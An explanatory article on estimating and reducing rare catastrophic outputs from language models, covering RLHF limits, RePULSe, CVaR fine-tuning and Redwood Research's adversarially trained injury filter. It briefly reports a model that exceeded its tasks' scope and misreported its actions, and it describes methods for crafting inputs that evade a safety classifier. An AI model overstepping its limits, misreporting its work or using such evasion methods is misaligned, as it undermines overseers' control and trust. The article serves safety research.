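# Reducing the probability of rare, worst-case outputs from language models

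## When does a rare failure of a language model matter?

A language model is a program that takes a prompt, such as a question or the opening of a story, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete. The same prompt can therefore lead to different outputs, and an unwanted output may have a tiny but nonzero probability. Estimating and reducing that probability is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend.

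Developers train a language model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection and so learns to imitate both the good and the bad text in it. A 2023 proposal would bring human judgements into this stage. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained model, either on a smaller set of chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which outputs receive a numerical reward and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Developers can also add a classifier, a second model that reads the prompt and a proposed output and scores how likely the output is to be unacceptable. The system rejects any output that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad outputs but also rejects more good ones.

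Much of the argument about training turns on one more quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a probability distribution P lies from another distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)], summed over all outputs y.

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two match. It is an average weighted by P's probabilities, so outputs that are rare under P hardly affect it. Suppose two models differ only in their failure rates, which are one in a million for the first and one in a trillion for the second. The divergence of the first from the second is about 0.000013 (with natural logarithms), although the first fails a million times as often. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the same weakness in a method for modelling a network's internal activity. A feature that signals lethality might matter a great deal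 to the chance of a catastrophe but be almost useless for describing typical inputs, and minimising KL divergence would then do little to capture it.

### The failure rate and the worst prompt

To count failures, we need a yes-or-no test c(x, y), which equals 1 if output y is an unacceptable response to prompt x and 0 otherwise. The test has to depend on the prompt because an answer like "yes, go ahead" is harmless when the user asks about lunch but dangerous when they ask about mixing bleach with ammonia.

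For a single prompt x, let p(x) be the probability that the model's output fails the test. This is the prompt's elicitation probability. The failure rate F is the average of p(x) over prompts from a stated distribution D:

F = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D.

Two models can have the same F but very different worst cases. Suppose one model fails with probability one in ten million on every prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in ten million and never fails on the rest. The worst prompt has an elicitation probability of one in ten million for the first model and 1 for the second, so anyone who learns that prompt can make the second model fail at will. F also depends on D, so if users start to send different prompts, the second model's failure rate can rise by orders of magnitude even though the model hasn't changed.

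### What volume does to a small number

Suppose that F is one in a million. The expected number of failures in N queries is N × F, so a billion queries give about 1,000. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − F)^N,

because each query passes without a failure with probability 1 − F and all N of them have to pass. For F at one in a million this gives:

| Queries (N) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
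|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

A billion queries is a plausible figure. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that might process billions of queries every day. A test of a thousand queries on the model in the table would find no failures 999 times in 1,000. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a day of a billion queries, F would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Over a year at that volume, it would have to be about one in 36 trillion.

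The formula assumes independent queries from a fixed D, but real traffic doesn't meet these assumptions. The expected number of failures is the same without independence, but failures may come in clumps, for instance when a prompt that always fails circulates among users for a week. A month with no failures is then more likely than the formula gives, but a bad week has more failures. People who look for failures on purpose also change D. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that looks entirely ineffective after thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after a million attempts in the real world.

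### Many small harms and one irreversible harm

The total harm from a thousand failures depends on what each one does. If a model gives N responses, and each has probability F of being a rude reply that does harm h, the expected total harm is N × F × h. This total grows in proportion to the number of responses, and halving F halves it. The developer can also collect the rude replies and train on them.

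If a single failure can cause a disaster from which nobody recovers, later failures hardly matter. The relevant risk is the probability of at least one failure, which is 1 − (1 − F)^N for N independent queries that each fail with probability F. Cutting F from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the expected failures in a billion queries from 1,000 to 100. That is a large gain if the failures are rude replies, but practically no gain if the first one is fatal, because at least one failure is still almost certain. Lowering F starts to reduce this risk noticeably only once N × F falls to around 1 or below.

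In *Learning with catastrophes*, Paul Christiano (2016), who later founded the Alignment Research Center, defined a catastrophe as something so harmful that people would not accept even one occurrence. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He scored a learning algorithm separately on the probability of a catastrophic failure and on the total reward assuming no such failure occurs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses his related idea of "acceptability". Developers can be content with a model that behaves acceptably on every input, including the worst, and earns a high average reward on its ordinary work.

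Ordinary reward and the risk of catastrophe can be combined into one number, but only by giving the risk an extreme weight. *Online learning 3: adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* does this for an agent that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options. It defines the net payoff of a choice as R − C/τ, where R is the ordinary reward (between 0 and 1), C is the risk of catastrophe and τ is the tolerance for risk, which may be as small as 10⁻²⁰. At that value of τ, a one-in-a-trillion risk of catastrophe in a single choice cancels the reward from 100 million perfect choices. Anyone who thinks this penalty is absurdly large is assuming a larger τ, and the size of τ is a value judgement that no experiment will settle.

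### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In other settings, rare failures can safely be corrected later. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that they care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This condition is demanding because it requires, for example, that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from humans.

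His formal version runs as follows. An AI system receives inputs x₁, x₂, … x_T and produces an output for each, so T is the number of decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Two further quantities describe the stakes:

- ρ is a bound on how much the choice of output at any one step can change that utility;
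- k is the delay before the system learns from its mistakes: developers can train it on all data up to step t before it has to make the decision at step t + k.

In the low-stakes case, the goal is to get a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O means "up to a constant factor".

Average performance is enough because the permitted shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. If we ignore the constant factor and set ρ and k to 1, the permitted shortfall is 1,000 after a million decisions, or a thousandth of a unit per decision. After a hundred million decisions it is 10,000, or a ten-thousandth of a unit per decision. The total loss keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and the loss per decision tends to zero.

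The first part of the derivation shows that the total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls at the single steps, none of which can exceed ρ. U_t already assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, so the utility after the system's actual output at step t equals the utility of an aligned output at step t + 1, and the intermediate terms cancel when the differences are added. The second part comes from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that keep learning as data arrive. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, keeps such a sum to the order of √T if the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one). Developers don't have to anticipate the difficult cases beforehand, because when the inputs change and the system behaves badly for a while, they can end the bad period by training it on the new inputs.

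Christiano acknowledges that this is not a theorem for actual language models, because the loss functions of neural networks are not convex. He offers a heuristic argument that something like the bound should hold anyway. He also assumes a perfect objective, meaning that developers can compute the utilities U_t exactly. The setting appeals to him because it separates the search for a good objective from the problem of robustness.

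The argument fails when a single decision can be catastrophic, because retraining at step t + k doesn't help if the harm at step t cannot be undone. Suppose there are a million decisions worth one unit each. With ρ = 1 and k = 1, the bound permits a loss of 1,000 units out of a million. If a single output could destroy everything, ρ would be a million, and the bound would permit a loss of a billion units. That is a thousand times the total at stake, so the bound would no longer rule out any outcome.

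The total damage a system can do before retraining is ρk, so delay matters as well as size. A model that answers a billion queries a day and is retrained monthly makes about 30 billion decisions between retrainings, so ρ has to be very small to keep ρk small.

Whether the condition holds depends on where a model is deployed as well as on the model itself. The same model with the same F may be in a low-stakes setting when it suggests film titles and in a high-stakes one when it has free access to a company's servers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues for the safety of a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside a company. It accepts that some proportion of the system's outputs will be misaligned, but treats the deployment as low-stakes on the assumption that the surrounding environment is secure enough. If the environment is not secure enough, a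 low rate of bad outputs is not enough to show that the system is safe.

Failures to stay within limits are a problem for models that act on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes a model that tended to exceed the scope of its tasks and did not always disclose its actions accurately, but gives no failure rate. OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

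### Redwood's simplification: easy oversight, high stakes

In Christiano's setting, no single decision is dangerous, but decisions are hard to judge. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the opposite simplification in 2022, assuming that a single decision can be dangerous but is easy to judge. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) define a high-stakes setting by a measure of average performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in deployment. They assume an oversight process that can safely recognise a catastrophe in any new example but costs too much to run on every one. People might label a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the deployed system produces hundreds of millions.

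This remains hard even with a flawless judge. At a failure rate of one in a million, 30,000 labelled outputs have about a 3% chance of containing a failure, while a deployment of 300 million outputs would contain about 300. Ziegler and colleagues point out that such failures can be missing from training simply because they are rare, even if the inputs don't change. Changed inputs, hostile users and models that behave well only during training add to the difficulty. Redwood deliberately chose a modest task to test its methods, filtering out story continuations in which somebody gets hurt.

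AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview with the paper's first author, discusses the two halves of alignment, "scalable oversight" and "catastrophe minimization". Redwood worked on the assumption that methods that greatly reduce the risk in each simplified setting would combine to reduce it in the general one.

Much depends on that assumption, and a judge who recognises every catastrophe is hard to find. Christiano noted in 2016 that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human, and he wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training. According to the Alignment Research Center, nobody currently knows how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful model would almost never set off. Progress on the high-stakes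 half therefore depends on the low-stakes half to define c.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Christiano argues that low-stakes failures can add up to a catastrophe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change, to infrastructure or government for instance, has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision by an AI system could do much damage there. Yet if humans cannot understand what the systems are doing, things can get worse in a thousand small steps that nobody recognises as harmful, and the result can be as bad as a sudden seizure of power.

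The objection is sound but does not contradict his bound, which assumes a perfect objective. Retraining corrects only what the objective marks as wrong. If each small step passes the test c, the measured failure rate is zero, more retraining changes nothing, and a filter that enforces c perfectly lets every step through. Lowering F helps with failures that people can recognise but that do their damage before anyone can respond. The gradual harm Christiano describes requires a better test.

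## Why does ordinary fine-tuning leave rare failures behind?

Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a pretrained model to avoid unacceptable outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer and supplies the reward for training. This removes common faults quickly but leaves rare ones behind, for two reasons. Bad outputs keep some probability even at the optimum of the usual training objective, and training reduces an output's probability more slowly as the output becomes rarer.

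### The optimum keeps some bad outputs

Let p₀(y|x) be the probability of output y to prompt x before reinforcement learning, π(y|x) the probability during it, and r(x, y) the reward. For each prompt, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖p₀), with y drawn from π.

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and β is its weight. Developers include it because a model trained on reward alone tends to exploit errors in the reward model or collapse into a few repetitive outputs. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained a small model without the penalty to complete "This man is a" in a non-toxic way. Near the end of training, its typical completions were "member member" and "contributor contributor".

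The objective has a known optimum:

π*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its highest, zero, when π equals π*.

An exponential is never zero, so any output that was possible before training is still possible at the optimum. If a bad output scores Δ lower than a typical one, training multiplies its odds by exp(−Δ/β). Suppose the bad output starts with a probability of 0.001 and Δ is 5. With β = 1, its probability falls to about 0.001 × 0.0067, or roughly 7 in a million. That is a 150-fold improvement, but a billion such queries would still produce thousands of failures:

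| Penalty weight β | Probability of the bad output at the optimum | Expected failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 in a million | 82,000 |
| 1 | 6.7 in a million | 6,700 |
| 0.5 | 45 in a billion | 45 |
| 0.25 | 2 in a trillion | 0.002 |

Lowering the penalty weight β would make bad outputs rarer, but it would also weaken the protection against exploiting the reward model. A larger reward gap would help too, but reward models give scores in a limited range. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, scores usually ran from about −10 to 10 and β was 2, so a gap of 14 points would divide the odds of a bad output by only about 1,100.

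Zhao and colleagues point out that the penalty also forces a trade-off. Since π* achieves the highest possible value of the objective, any model with a lower failure rate must score worse on it. In principle, the loss is tiny. If π* gives the bad output probability q, removing that output and rescaling the rest lowers the objective by −β log(1 − q), which is about βq. In the example with β = 1, this is about 0.000007 units of reward. Average performance is therefore almost the same whether the failure is removed or left in, so an objective built on averages creates little pressure to remove it.

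### The training signal fades

Training may also stop well short of the optimum. REINFORCE, one of the simplest and most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, follows the gradient

E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average reward. The model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and the update raises the output's probability if the score is above b and lowers it if the score is below. Training therefore directly lowers a bad output's probability only when the model produces that output. Otherwise its probability can fall only indirectly, because other outputs gain probability or because training against similar outputs generalises to the bad one.

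If a failure occurs once in a million outputs, 100,000 samples contain 0.1 failures on average, and training runs in research are often not much larger than this. In the smaller of Zhao and colleagues' two main set-ups, ordinary reinforcement learning made four passes over 20,000 prompts with five outputs per prompt, or 400,000 outputs in all. A one-in-a-million failure would appear 0.4 times on average in the entire run.

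A simplified model shows how severe the slowdown can be. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, and the bad one has reward Δ lower than the good one. Each output has one adjustable number, and a softmax turns the two numbers into probabilities. If training follows the exact gradient without a KL penalty, the bad output's probability p falls at a rate of about 2Δp² once p is small. After a long time t, p is roughly 1/(2Δt), so each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the last. If going from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand takes an hour, going from one in a hundred thousand to one in a million takes 100 hours. Real networks can improve faster than this because their outputs share parameters, so training against one insult may make others less likely too. But they are trained on finite samples, and most updates contain no example of the failure.

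Developers can penalize bad outputs more harshly, for instance by subtracting an extra amount from low rewards. Each failure that appears in training then has a larger effect on the model, but failures don't appear any more often.

### RePULSe: training a second model to find failures

Zhao and colleagues address the sampling problem with RePULSe ("Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences"). The method trains a second language model to produce bad outputs, then trains the main model to make those outputs less likely.

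The method starts from a target distribution that favours low rewards:

σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(−λ r(x, y)).

A larger λ shifts more probability to the outputs with the lowest scores. In the earlier example, the bad output had a probability of 7 in a million after fine-tuning and a reward 5 below typical. With λ = 3, σ gives it a probability of about 96%. The formula still contains π, so σ gives most weight to the bad outputs that the main model is relatively likely to produce, and σ changes as that model is trained.

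Sampling exactly from σ is infeasible because it would require a sum over all possible outputs, so RePULSe trains the second model, q, to imitate σ. For each prompt, q generates several outputs and the reward model scores them. Importance sampling then reweights the outputs to correct for the differences between q and σ.

The main model receives the ordinary REINFORCE update plus an extra term,

−γ E[∇ log π(y|x)], with y drawn from σ,

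which directly lowers the probability of the outputs that q has found. The weight γ controls how strongly, and γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning. The best values were usually between 0.1 and 0.2, and higher ones did too much damage to average performance. Zhao and colleagues first tried a REINFORCE update on these outputs instead, with their own average reward as the baseline, and got poor results. Almost all of the outputs were bad, so the least bad ones scored above the baseline and became more likely.

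The second model, q, has to cover many kinds of failure, because the extra term does nothing about a kind that q never produces. RePULSe therefore trains q by minimising KL(σ‖q), which is weighted by σ's probabilities, rather than KL(q‖σ), which is weighted by q's. Suppose σ divides its probability equally between insults and instructions for theft, while q produces the instructions one time in a million and insults otherwise. KL(q‖σ) is then only about 0.7, but KL(σ‖q) is about 6.2, because half of its weight falls on the instructions that q almost never produces. One way of estimating the gradient of KL(σ‖q) made an output even more likely if all of q's samples for a prompt happened to be that output. Zhao and colleagues chose an estimator that makes no change in that case.

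They also show that if the main model supplied the samples, the extra term would on average be equivalent to changing the reward. Much of RePULSe's advantage should therefore come from finding failures more often, and they test this with a version that lacks the separate model q.

### What the RePULSe experiments found

The first experiment was small enough for the researchers to calculate the failure rate almost exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", using a toxicity classifier as the reward model and limiting outputs to two tokens. An output was bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. They calculated the total probability of a bad output by adding the probability of a bad first token to the probability of a bad second token after each of the roughly 50,000 other first tokens.

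REINFORCE and PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, while average reward was nearly the same for all methods. A fading gradient would produce this pattern. However, this test had no KL penalty, so nothing stopped the models from writing "member member". With a strong KL penalty (a weight of 10), RePULSe still had fewer bad outputs than REINFORCE with a harsher reward, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

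The main experiments used ordinary chat models, though still small ones:

| | Smaller set-up | Larger set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum output length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL penalty weight | 0.2 | 2 |
| Definition of a bad output | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
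| Test outputs per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

The training prompts mixed harmless and adversarial requests, and the test prompts were new ones from the same mix. Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE, REINFORCE with a harsher penalty for low rewards, and RePULSe without the second model. They plotted average return against the proportion of bad outputs, with 95% confidence intervals from 5,000 bootstrap resamples (repeated random draws from the results). RePULSe offered better trade-offs than the alternatives in both set-ups, although in the smaller one the advantage appeared only at low rates of bad outputs.

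These failures were rare, but far more common than one in a million. The researchers also measured the average return of the worst 0.01% of outputs in the smaller set-up and the worst 0.3% in the larger one. They chose these fractions so that the outputs would score about as low as those they had defined as bad, which suggests failure rates of very roughly 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000. The tests could not have measured much lower rates. At one in a million, all 500,000 test outputs from ten runs of the smaller model would contain an average of only 0.5 failures.

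RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. The researchers used an automated search to add ten tokens to a harmful request and counted the attack as successful if any of 1,000 outputs scored below the threshold. Fewer attacks succeeded against the models trained with RePULSe, but the test covered only ten requests.

Each step needs one set of outputs from each model, which roughly doubles the computation. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still did better, but probably because ordinary training had nearly stopped improving by then. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to settle, RePULSe could beat the alternatives when all methods made the same number of passes over the data, but it was far behind when the alternatives made twice as many.

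The method may be harder to apply to larger models. A well-trained model rarely produces bad outputs, so a second model, q, that starts as a copy of it has few bad outputs to learn from. Training q then runs into the same problem of finding rare failures. A capable q would also be dangerous if misused, since its purpose is to produce harmful outputs.

### Training on the worst fraction of outcomes

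An older idea from risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is to replace the average reward with the average over the worst outcomes. For a random reward R and a risk level α between 0 and 1, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the reward that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. At α = 0.1, the objective is the average reward of the worst 10%, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary average.

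*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts RLHF to focus training on the worst outputs. The method generates a batch of outputs and scores them. At first it updates the model on the whole batch, because a model trained only on bad examples early on may never learn what a good answer looks like. It then gradually narrows the updates to the fraction α of outputs with the lowest returns.

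One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, including reviews that began very negatively. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The scores for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, were −1.51 and −1.11, but they came from a single run that covered only 70% of the training data. Risk-averse training made other measures modestly worse. Average return during training, including the KL penalty, was lower than under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of good text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Because the sentiment scores are for difficult prompts, they don't show how often the model gives a terrible answer to an ordinary one.

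A 2026 experiment gives a more direct view of the trade-off. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained separate copies of the small model Pythia-70M with Chaudhary's method at different risk levels, and then scored each copy on several fractions of its outputs. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Worst 20% of outputs, trained at α = 0.1 | Worst 20%, trained at α = 0.9 | Worst 80%, trained at α = 0.1 | Worst 80%, trained at α = 0.9 |
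|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Training on the worst 10% improved the worst outputs in all three tasks. The near-average score fell only for film reviews, by 0.10, which is well within the variation between runs (standard deviation about 0.25). Near the optimum, improving the worst outputs may unavoidably lower average performance somewhat, but at these risk levels the effect was too small to show up clearly.

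Liu and colleagues contribute a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it should be without retraining. They also tested this approach on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and report that it performs comparably to models trained separately for each risk level. The Llama experiment extends tail-focused training to a model eight times the size of the largest in the RePULSe experiments. However, the risk levels used in training ranged from the worst 10% to the worst 90%.

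That is far from one in a million. A failure with probability p that scores Δ below the cut-off lowers the CVaR by pΔ/α. At α = 0.1, a one-in-a-million failure therefore has ten times the weight it would have in an ordinary average, which is still negligible. Setting α to one in a million would solve this in principle, but the method would then have to generate about a million outputs for each one it kept. Every method that selects from the model's own samples has this problem, which RePULSe tries to avoid with its second model. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that people's comparisons of two outputs are harder to apply to a tail objective than to total reward.

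### When the reward model misjudges the failure

Every method so far relies on the reward model to give bad outputs low scores. Suppose the output in the earlier example, with a prior probability of 0.001, is bad. If the reward model gives it a typical score, Δ is zero and the formula for the optimum leaves its probability at 0.001. If the reward model scores it 2 points above typical, its probability rises to about 0.007 when β = 1. More training or a better search for low scores would not correct either result.

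Even a small share of wrongly scored failures can limit the whole approach. Suppose failures have a total probability of 1,000 in a million before fine-tuning, and the reward model scores 99% of them, by probability, 5 points below typical outputs but gives the other 1% typical scores. At the optimum, the low-scoring failures fall from 990 to about 7 in a million and the others stay at 10, for a total of about 17. A perfect version of RePULSe could remove the 7 but not the 10, so it would cut the remaining failure rate by less than half. Generalisation might also reduce the missed failures somewhat if they resemble the low-scoring ones, but it would be unwise to count on this for failures that look harmless.

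This problem also affects the evidence, because in the main RePULSe experiments the reward model used in training also determines which test outputs count as bad. A harmful answer with a high score therefore counts as a success in both training and testing. Zhao and colleagues read samples before setting the score thresholds and found that most outputs below them were egregiously bad, but they say these conservative thresholds miss some undesirable outputs. The toy experiment is better in this respect because its list of bad words is separate from the toxicity classifier that supplied the reward.

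Liu and colleagues warn that reward models are imperfect proxies for human judgement and that training against them can produce superficial improvements. As a partial check, they had another language model, Gemma-4-31B-it, rate the outputs for safety. Its ratings broadly agreed with the original results. This makes it less likely that the gains came from quirks of one reward model, though two models can make the same mistakes.

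Outputs can also receive a low reward without being dangerous. When asked about the health benefits of drinking water, the second model in the larger RePULSe set-up drifted into a list of metals, including cadmium, lead and mercury. That answer deserves a low score, but a method meant to prevent catastrophes would waste effort on it. If a reward model scores nonsense and serious harm on the same scale, much of the search may be directed towards nonsense.

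RePULSe can't reveal its reward model's blind spots, because it looks for outputs with low scores, and the failures that the reward model misses have normal or high scores. To find these failures, developers have to search for outputs that the reward model accepts but a more reliable judge, such as a careful human reader, rejects. They can then train the reward model on its mistakes before using it to train or filter anything else.

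## How well does an adversarially trained filter prevent failures?

Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a classifier fails and training it on them. Redwood's injury experiment used this method to build a filter for a story-writing model. The filter cut the failure rate about 800-fold, to roughly 3 in 100,000, but a classifier without adversarial training achieved the same reduction with a very strict threshold. Adversarial training made failures harder to find on purpose but did not measurably reduce them on ordinary prompts.

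### The task and the system

The system received three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth without introducing an injury. Redwood wanted a task that non-experts could judge and small models could do fairly well, although no program could check the answers.

The instructions to the human labellers defined the test c(x, y). A completion failed if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an injury in the prompt was worse than a reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and had to have begun by the end of the sentence. Illness and death also counted.

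The generator was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Redwood fine-tuned it on fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about existing characters. Redwood mistakenly used only the alphabetically first part of the archive, so a disproportionate number of the stories were about the teenage spy Alex Rider.

The classifier was a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues trained the first version on 166,210 snippets, each a prompt and a completion. Injuries are rare in random snippets, so they selected stories with wording that suggested an injury, such as "sliced" near a weapon but not near food. Ten percent of the training snippets were injurious. To make the classifier cautious, they counted "unsure" labels as injuries and included injurious snippets up to five times in the training data.

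For each prompt, the system drew a completion from the generator and the classifier scored it. If the score was above the threshold, the system drew again, for up to 100 attempts in total. If all 100 failed, it output nothing. If the filter accepts a fraction a of the completions for a prompt, the probability that the system outputs nothing is (1 − a)^100. This is practically zero when a is 75%, 13% when a is 2%, and 61% when a is 0.5%.

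### Three rounds of attacks

An adversarial example in this experiment was any injurious snippet that the classifier scored as safe. Redwood collected them in three rounds and trained a new classifier after each:

| Attack | Snippets added to training | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

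In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit any snippet that scored below 5% and that they believed described an injury. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, changing names and details but not the events. Redwood kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people label them, since many no longer described an injury.

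In the third round, contractors started from an injurious snippet and edited it. The web page highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word opened a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. In one session, the original sentence described a search through more than a hundred bodies in a building and scored 67%. After 23 minutes of swapping words and adding a clause about smuggling, the contractor had lowered the score to 0.2%, although the sentence still included the rotting bodies.

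The contractors could write completions that the generator would almost never produce, which made their job easier and yielded more data. Ziegler also defended this choice on AXRP, arguing that a future generator trying to get something past the filter might not stick to its usual kind of output.

Redwood had less success with automated attacks. An edit that lowers the score may also remove the injury, and only a person can reliably tell whether it has. The researchers tried to train a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often disagreed because one had wrongly rejected a harmless snippet, and the model's examples lacked variety.

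### A very strict threshold at little cost

Any filter can avoid failures by rejecting everything, so Redwood also measured how much the filter reduced quality. Raters compared filtered completions with unfiltered ones, and a tie counted as half a win for each. A score of 50% therefore meant no loss of quality. Redwood chose the lowest threshold at which the lower end of the score's 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%.

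The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%. At a threshold of 0.2%, the system discards a completion even if the classifier gives it a 99.7% chance of being harmless. The filter discarded about a quarter of all harmless completions, but the generator could try again. In a direct check on 5,000 prompts, the filtered output of the final classifier scored 49.4%, plus or minus 0.7 points, which means its share of losses was about 1.2 percentage points higher than its share of wins.

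The filter also added only a modest amount of computation. In actual use it rejected 50–60% of proposed completions, because violent prompts need many draws. That is 2 to 2.5 draws per accepted completion. For some prompts, no draw was acceptable. These included a scene in which a paintball hits a character, a potion recipe with stewed animal ingredients and an encyclopedic passage about an irregular heartbeat. Each counted as a loss in the quality score, but there were too few to change the average much.

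Stories are an easy test for strict thresholds, because many different sentences can continue a story equally well. Ziegler expected such strict thresholds to significantly reduce quality on tasks with a narrower range of good outputs. For example, a filter this strict might reject every correct answer a medical assistant could give about overdoses, and sampling again would not help. The raters also judged only one sentence at a time, with loose instructions to prefer coherent English that made sense in the story. A series of safe but dull sentences might still make a noticeably worse story.

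### The failure rate after filtering

Three quantities determine how often a filtered system fails:

- b is the base rate, the share of the generator's completions that are failures;
- m is the false negative rate, the share of those failures that the filter accepts;
- A is the acceptance rate, the share of all completions that the filter accepts.

Failures that get through make up b × m of all completions, while accepted completions make up A. The failure rate among accepted completions is therefore

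F = b × m / A.

Redwood tested its classifiers on 100,033 random snippets, of which people labelled 2,447 as injurious, so b was 2.45%. The baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, missed two of them, so m was 0.082%. It also rejected 25.5% of the harmless snippets, which left A at about 73%. This gives

F = 0.0245 × 0.00082 / 0.73 ≈ 0.000028, or 0.0028%.

Ziegler and colleagues report 0.0030%. The small difference arises because the real system keeps drawing new outputs for the same prompt, so the filter has more chances to make a mistake on a violent prompt, and the reported figure gives such prompts more weight.

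By this formula, raising A from 73% to 100% would reduce F by only about a quarter, so any large reduction has to come from lowering b or m. With b and A unchanged, a failure rate of one in a million would require a filter that misses one injury in about 34,000, compared with about one in 1,200 for Redwood's baseline.

Adversarial training did not bring the filter measurably closer to that goal. To make a fair comparison, the researchers kept every training set the same size by removing one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added:

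| Classifier | Injuries missed (of 2,447) | Harmless snippets rejected | Failure rate after filtering | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
| With hand-written examples | 3 | 27.0% | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 27.8% | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 24.5% | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

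The best classifier missed one fewer injury than the worst. Ziegler and colleagues warn that these intervals, though wide, are probably still too narrow. Every classifier missed more injuries at looser thresholds, but there was still no clear difference between them. Ziegler later said this was unsurprising in hindsight. Adversarial training did not visibly harm ordinary performance.

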